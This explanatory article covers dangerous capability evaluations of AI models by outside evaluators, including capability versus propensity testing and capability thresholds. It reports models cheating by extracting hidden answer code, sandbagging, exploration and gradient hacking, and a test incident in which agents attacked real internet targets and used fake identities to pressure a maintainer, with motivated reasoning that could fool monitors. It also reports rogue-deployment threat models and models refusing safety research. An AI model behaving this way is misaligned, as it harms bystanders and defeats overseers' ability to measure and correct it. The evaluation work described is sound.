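# Dangerous capability evaluations of AI models by outside evaluators

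## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and why have outsiders run one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm possible, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, helping a novice towards a biological weapon, or greatly speeding up AI research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the idea at length. It concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and lists nine abilities to test for. These include cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to escape the machine it runs on, earn money and pay for computers to run more AI systems. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do when given a task, and a different kind of evaluation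 covers what it tends to do when it has a choice.

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. In June 2026, for example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological abilities of AI models, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design sequences that would get past such software. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that one version of the model found a way past a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. The method was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to use, so the result falls well short of a recipe for a weapon, but it does show ability at one step toward making one. The version that OpenAI was preparing to release refused the task outright.

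A model is a trained system that takes in text or images and returns an answer. An agent is a model working through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software that lets it do this is called a harness. Developers add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and by putting filters around it that block dangerous questions and answers. A helpful-only model, which SecureBio and OpenAI also call "railfree", is a version without trained refusals that will attempt any request, however harmful. Evaluators ask for one because safeguards can fail, and because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

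Companies and regulators use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they require stronger precautions. A developer's safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to precautions; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly inside the company, monitoring everything it does there, encrypting its saved versions and strengthening protections against harmful use.

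### One engagement from start to finish

Two outside evaluators, SecureBio and METR, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and described their methods. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that mainly studies how much AI agents can do without human help.

An engagement begins with an agreement on scope and terms. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and chose to focus on capability, because it judged that capability limits the risk of losing control of current models more than alignment does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for research and publication once the company has approved it in writing, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential.

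The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version through an API, which lets the evaluator's programs send requests to a model on the company's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to its Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. For SecureBio, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions. The evaluator has to keep what it receives confidential. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they discuss it by codename.

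The next step is to design the tests. SecureBio combined four sets of difficult biology questions, three sets of multi-step tasks for agents, and open-ended conversations between SecureBio's scientists and the model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. METR used its existing collection of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability.

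GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its 50 per cent time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, if cheating counted as success. Discarding the suspect runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

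The company comments before the evaluator publishes its findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that they were checking for confidential information, and it said it had changed no conclusions as a result. But it also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. SecureBio lets developers identify business secrets for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. It also withholds biological details that could be dangerous.

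Both evaluators published their own accounts, and OpenAI decided whether to release the model. On 26 June 2026 it released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio then tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers on that test refused more than 90 per cent. Users may also have different levels of access to a released model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the cyber results published for GPT-6 Astra reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

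### Three jobs with one name

METR and SecureBio ran tests of their own choosing on GPT-5.6 Sol. People also use "external evaluation" to describe two other kinds of work, which produce different evidence.

Outsiders can review the developer's tests. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. It did that training itself and asked outsiders to examine the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. METR has done similar reviews of Anthropic's documents, including the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reviewer can discover that a test measures textbook biology when it should measure the skills needed to build a weapon.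 But a reviewer cannot find errors that appear only when the test runs, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

The remaining job is expert probing, in which specialists work with the model and judge how useful it is. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model and had them work through their own scenarios from start to finish. To judge uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the help they would otherwise have, the experts scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. SecureBio also includes expert probing in its assessments. In April 2026, it had three scientists spend about 22 hours talking with two early versions of GPT-5.5 during one week of access (SecureBio, 2026). Such sessions can reveal help that a fixed list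 of questions would miss, but they produce expert opinions about uplift and don't measure whether a novice actually succeeds.

A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower than an audit of a company's practices. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an assessment in this sense. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies rather than a single model, and designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of product releases. A capability test can inform such an assessment, but it cannot show whether a company's monitoring works or whether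 its managers act on warnings.

### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most specialise. METR measures autonomy, above all in software work and AI research. SecureBio covers biology. Irregular tests cyber-attack capability, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working exploit for it. Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, so much of its work concerns propensity.

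The government testing bodies most active in dangerous capability evaluations are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier capabilities and the safeguards against biological misuse, and their work has led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. AISI also runs long simulated network attacks. The two belong to an international network, founded in November 2024, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has turned its attention to the science of evaluation and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

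### From the GPT-4 test to the commitments of 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and its test of GPT-4 in early 2023 set the pattern for later work. The team tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources on its own. They connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this agent, given a cloud computing account and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding its traces on a server. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model was ineffective at autonomous replication.

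That finding was limited evidence of safety because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. Retellings have also exaggerated the test's best-known episode, in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human had suggested and facilitated the model's actions.

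Later in 2023 the team described its methods and broader results in full in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). In the accompanying summary, *ARC Evals new report*, the team wrote that it was highly unlikely that casual users could bring the tested versions of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. They also wrote that better prompts and supporting software could make the agents considerably more capable.

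Regular outside testing did not begin right away. In 2024 critics complained that the companies hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but had apparently received no comparable early access since. Google DeepMind was one exception. It gave outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work as informal pilots and said that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

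By 2025 outside testing was more regular, at least at OpenAI, which named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Political pressure came in 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The same month, California's governor signed laws to set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

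### Why not leave it to the developer?

A company that tests its own model also wants to sell it, and its staff may interpret ambiguous results to fit what they already believe. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outsiders. Outsiders may also know things that the developer does not. Few AI companies employ many virologists, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some testing involves classified subjects on which a developer may lack both data and expertise. Agreement between teams using different methods is also better evidence than one team's result. Finally, the public has more reason to believe a reassuring finding from an evaluator that has nothing to gain by it. Such a finding is less credible when the developer controls what the evaluator may publish, and METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight.

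The main argument for internal teams is that they know the model better. Shevlane and colleagues wanted more outside audits but wrote that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a developer's researchers understand the model's design and have deeper access than an API allows. An outsider who does not know how to get the best from a model may underestimate its capabilities. Some experiments are also too large for most outsiders. OpenAI had outsiders review its gpt-oss work partly because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat it.

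These are good reasons to keep internal testing, but they don't address the worry about self-interest, and developers can close some of the gap in knowledge by sharing more with outsiders. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' full abilities. In November 2026 it also signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the work, the groups' staff may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers who built them.

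## How does this differ from checking whether a model would deceive its developers?

SecureBio's tests showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could find a way past DNA screening software when scientists asked it to. They did not show whether the model would do so unasked, or whether it would hide this from OpenAI. Answering those questions requires a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Deceiving its developers is one form of misalignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people set for it.

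Capability and propensity can vary separately. The table below combines them for a single harmful act, such as breaking into a network without permission or giving developers false results. "Would" means that the model does the act at a meaningful rate when it has the chance, regardless of its internal workings.

| | Would do it | Would not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Can do it | The model is unsafe to release, and unsafe to run unsupervised inside the company. The developer has to contain it and correct its training. | The remaining danger comes from people who misuse or steal the model. Release depends on safeguards, security and the strength of the evidence for "would not". |
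| Cannot do it | The model poses little danger through this act for now. The developer has a fault to correct before a more capable successor arrives. | This act gives no reason to delay release. Evaluators test again when the model or its tools improve. |

When people use a model to do harm, they supply the intent and may find a way past its refusals, so its capability matters most. Harm that a model does of its own accord requires both capability and propensity, so good evidence that the model lacks either one lowers the risk. But evidence that a model lacks a capability goes out of date quickly, because the next model, or the same model with better tools, may have it.

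### Pushing a model and watching it

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator tries to get its best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes careful prompting, better tools and sometimes further training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on some measure of risk, such as the number of hidden flaws a model plants in a company's code each month. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a task similar to real use, gets the best performance they can on it and extrapolates from the result. One success in a hundred attempts is informative, because an attacker can also try a hundred times.

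The same pressure would ruin a propensity evaluation. If an evaluator tells a model to deceive someone and it does, the result shows only that the model follows instructions and is able to deceive. To learn whether the model would deceive unprompted, the evaluator has to create a situation in which deception would be useful, let the model choose what to do, and count how often it deceives. AISI has done this by giving models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused to do the work.

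Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also matters more in a propensity evaluation. A model may behave well in a deception test only because it recognises the test, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Recognising a capability test is not a problem if the model responds by trying hard, since that is what the evaluator wants. In November 2025 AISI said that tests for misalignment were still at an early stage, and called finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

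### What an evaluator has to assume

In 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger identified the assumption behind each of the main ways of testing a model. His argument explains why an evaluator can often trust a capability result more than an alignment result.

The simplest method is to give the model a set of tasks and score its answers, without training it on them. The evaluator then has to assume that the model is not choosing its answers to produce a particular verdict, since nothing in the procedure penalises a deliberately wrong answer. To do so, the model would first have to recognise the test, but Hubinger expected capable models to be good at that. Spotting a flaw in a fake setting is often easier than building a flawless one, though this is a plausible generalisation and has not been proven, since for some problems checking an answer is as hard as producing one. A cautious model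 could also behave well until it saw something no evaluator could fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factor.

Evaluators can also train the model on the task before scoring it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the behaviour that a scoring system rewards more common. A model that held back would lose reward, so training should remove the habit. This assumes the model does not engage in exploration hacking, which means never trying the approach that would succeed. For example, a model might be able to use a cloud computing account to train other models. If it never does so during training, there is no success to reward, and the ability stays hidden. Human demonstrations would help, but evaluators often choose reinforcement learning because people can score the task but cannot demonstrate it. Hubinger suggested starting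 from weak demonstrations and letting reinforcement learning build on them. A model that could not tell which tasks people were able to demonstrate also could not tell when it was safe to hold back.

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model to reproduce worked examples, then test it on other examples drawn at random from the same collection. The model does not choose what to try, so exploration hacking cannot arise. To hide an ability, it would have to interfere with the training itself. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors. Gradient hacking means behaving in a way that controls those changes. Hubinger gave the example of a model that always fails badly if it notices that its goal has changed. Any small step towards a new goal would then increase the error, so gradient descent would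 not change the goal. He thought gradient hacking was so difficult that evaluators could probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models were far beyond human ability, except with models that could edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

None of these methods settles whether a model is aligned. Both kinds of training make the model attempt the task, so they reveal what it can do when trained, not what it would have done by default. Testing without training shows the default behavior, but a deceptive model could manipulate the results. Hubinger hoped that researchers might eventually judge alignment by understanding a model's internal workings, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. In 2023 he considered this lack of a reliable method tolerable because the models of the time mostly could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That is harder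 to say now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, replied that supervised fine-tuning could fail for "more boring" reasons than gradient hacking. A model may perform a task best in a way that no human would. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts could make it worse. Demonstrations are also expensive, and evaluators may not be able to afford enough of them. This kind of training may also fail to bring out some abilities. For example, a model that learns as it works might apply a skill from tasks lasting days to tasks lasting a month, even though its developers have no effective way to train it on the longer ones.

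Deliberate underperformance can also survive training simply because the training tasks don't trigger it. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back only when asked to collude with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training won't correct the behavior.

The two positions lead to different standards of proof. On Hubinger's account, an evaluator who has good reason to think a model incapable of gradient hacking can treat its score after supervised fine-tuning as close to its real limit. Redwood Research treats whether elicitation has succeeded as an empirical question that no single assumption can settle. Researchers can study this question by building models that deliberately hide a known ability and checking whether training recovers it. However, a model built to hide an ability may differ from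 one that came to do so by itself, and the method cannot reveal an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

### Where the two questions meet

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a propensity that would make a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators therefore look for it even when they only want to measure capability. For example, when METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

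Test scores can also give clues that a model is sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests looking for a model that falls below the trend set by its predecessors, or that fails easy problems while solving hard ones. A model that sandbags on a few tasks risks a noticeable dip in its results. If it sandbags on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve it are likely to remove the behaviour. These clues are weakest for unusual abilities, such as manipulating the internal signals that a monitoring tool reads, because nobody knows how well a model should do on them. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

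Cheating distorts results in the other direction, by making a model look more capable than it is. It caused METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol to vary widely. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Capability results can reduce the need for propensity tests. A model that cannot keep a secret through a long task, or cannot plan without writing its plan down, would struggle to deceive developers who read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk of misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. If a model clearly lacks such abilities, its developer does not have to show that the model would never want to deceive. However, a model disposed to deceive would have a reason to fail a test of deception, so a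 finding of inability needs evidence besides the score, such as training that would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a capability test revealed a propensity that nobody had set out to measure. AISI was testing the attack skills of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the open internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

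| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

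The conditions of the test account for some of this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, and the disabled classifiers explain why nothing stopped the attack, not why the model deceived a stranger.

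Outside experts mostly criticised the lack of supervision. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI has since added such monitoring and restricted internet access.

The incident shows that the conduct was possible, but the figures give little indication of how often it would occur in ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic therefore reran the episode under controlled conditions. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the original record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

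*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays in which AISI tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The replays used simulated tools with no internet connection. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

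Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, the replays are strong evidence that an evaluator cannot measure propensity by asking a model whether an act would be wrong.

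The researchers also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' justifications about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 sometimes cited dates in 2026 as proof of an artificial setting, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. It used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in separate incidents, along with recklessness in pursuit of a task.

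This finding makes it harder to search for deception, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent may find a sincere-looking explanation of why the action is harmless. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the separate incidents for this reason. Any check for sandbagging that relies on the model's written reasoning has the same weakness.

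To test whether the behaviour was confined to one case, the AISI team placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
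| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but may belong in different cells of the two-by-two table. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mainly cited scope or harm as its reason. Even if its 300 runs were independent, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, and the runs are not fully independent because they repeat the same 100 scenarios.

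Test awareness also makes the comparison harder. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models suspected it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether those models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra instead said in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32 per cent may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real target, although the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the target was real.

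Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident is one reason to do so, because Mythos 5 made such a claim about a real person. OpenAI has also found that, in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, models reasoned that they were in a simulation.

### Means, motive and opportunity

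METR assessed both capability and propensity in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents are able to take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Neither a capability test nor a propensity test measures opportunity on its own.

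METR used its own tests, information from the companies, and the findings of a red-teamer (a person who plays the attacker to find weaknesses) who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the red-teamer's task was to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. In this kind of exercise, the red-teamer assumes the model has a motive and tests whether it would have the opportunity to act on it, and so can find weaknesses in monitoring without first settling whether the real model would exploit them.

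The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more independence than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could still withdraw without public notice before they approved the release of their private information. They could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

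METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to shut them down. The reassuring part of this conclusion rests on the agents' limited abilities, not on a finding that they would never try. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

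## What level of capability counts as dangerous?

METR's reassurance about rogue deployments was based on the agents' limited abilities. To set a capability threshold, a developer has to decide in advance what level of ability would be dangerous.

### From a harm to a test score

Analysts set a threshold by working backward from a harm. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets a "Critical Capability Level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. To find those abilities, analysts can split a path into the steps an attacker must complete and ask where attackers fail today. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of the abilities needed at that point a "bottleneck assessment".

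Take an invented example in which a criminal gang wants to shut down a regional electricity company and demand a ransom. The gang has to complete five steps:

1. Find the company's computers that face the internet.
2. Enter the office network, for instance with a stolen password.
3. Gain an administrator's rights there.
4. Cross from the office network to the separate network that controls the substations.
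5. Shut down the equipment and destroy the backups, so that staff cannot quickly restore power.

Suppose investigators report that gangs routinely manage the first three steps, because they can buy passwords and ready-made tools, but nearly always fail to cross into the control network. Crossing takes someone who knows industrial equipment and can work for days without setting off an alarm, and few such people work for gangs. A model would remove this obstacle if it could find and use a route into the control network, undetected and without expert guidance. A developer could adopt that ability as its capability threshold.

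The developer then needs an indicator, a test result that would show a model getting close. Evaluators could build a simulated company with both networks, realistic control equipment and working alarms, and start the model in the office network with an administrator's rights. The indicator would be the share of runs in which the model reaches a substation controller before an alarm goes off. It might treat two successes in ten runs as a sign that the model has the ability, since a gang can attack more than one company.

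Mistakes are possible at every point. The gang might use a model that passes the test and still be unable to destroy the backups, a problem few gangs had previously got far enough to face. If the gang bribed an engineer to let it into the control network, a model that fails the test could still help with the rest of the attack. The test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches a deliberately flawed system for a hidden piece of text, test real attack ability or only puzzle-solving. It also advises them to look for tests that are too easy to give any warning, or so hard that they miss risks already within reach.

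### Why the same ability can carry different risks

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm. In the electricity example, the developer might decide that its model should cause no more than one extra shutdown every ten years. The capability threshold limits what the model can do, and the indicator is the test result used as a proxy for that ability.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call a risk threshold a "risk tolerance". They want developers to pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of control (a measurable sign that the safeguards work). For example, if a model's score on the simulated network reached the danger level, its safeguards would have to reach a stated level of reliability before release.

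The safeguards matter because the expected harm depends on how many gangs get past them. If the model raised each gang's chance of shutting down a power company by two percentage points a year (an invented figure), the expected number of extra shutdowns a year would be the number of gangs trying, times the share that get past the safeguards, times 0.02. The risk threshold is one every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

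| Gangs trying | Share the safeguards stop | Extra shutdowns a year | Against the risk threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.04 | Below |
| 50 | 0% | 1.0 | Above |
| 50 | 95% | 0.05 | Below |
| 500 | 95% | 0.5 | Above |

The model has the same ability in every row, so it would get the same score on the simulated network. Whether it crosses the risk threshold depends on the number of gangs and the quality of the safeguards. The real calculation would be harder, because the gangs that get past safeguards are probably more skilled, and the model may make more or less difference to them than to the average gang.

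Developers write mostly capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities but nobody has a reliable count of the people who would misuse them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without an explicit risk threshold still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders then have difficulty examining that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't set the maximum probability of such harm that a risk threshold would also need.

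### The thresholds of three companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are among the most developed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, from April 2026, but the table gives the thresholds from the previous edition, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

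| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A separate threshold covers novel weapons: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop one. | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human intervention. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
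| Cyber | None | High: removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
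| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. A separate threshold covers automation: the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. |

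Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds mix ability with risk. They refer to "expected harm," which depends on how many people would misuse the model, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has reached them. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities more directly, and an evaluator can at least imagine a test for them.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it lets a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI similarly compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only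 with the previous one could find a small increase every time and never notice how large the total had become.

In the AI research threshold, "double" similarly means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 81, so doubling the rate means a gain of about 81 times in one year, not 18. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double progress.

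### What crossing a threshold triggers

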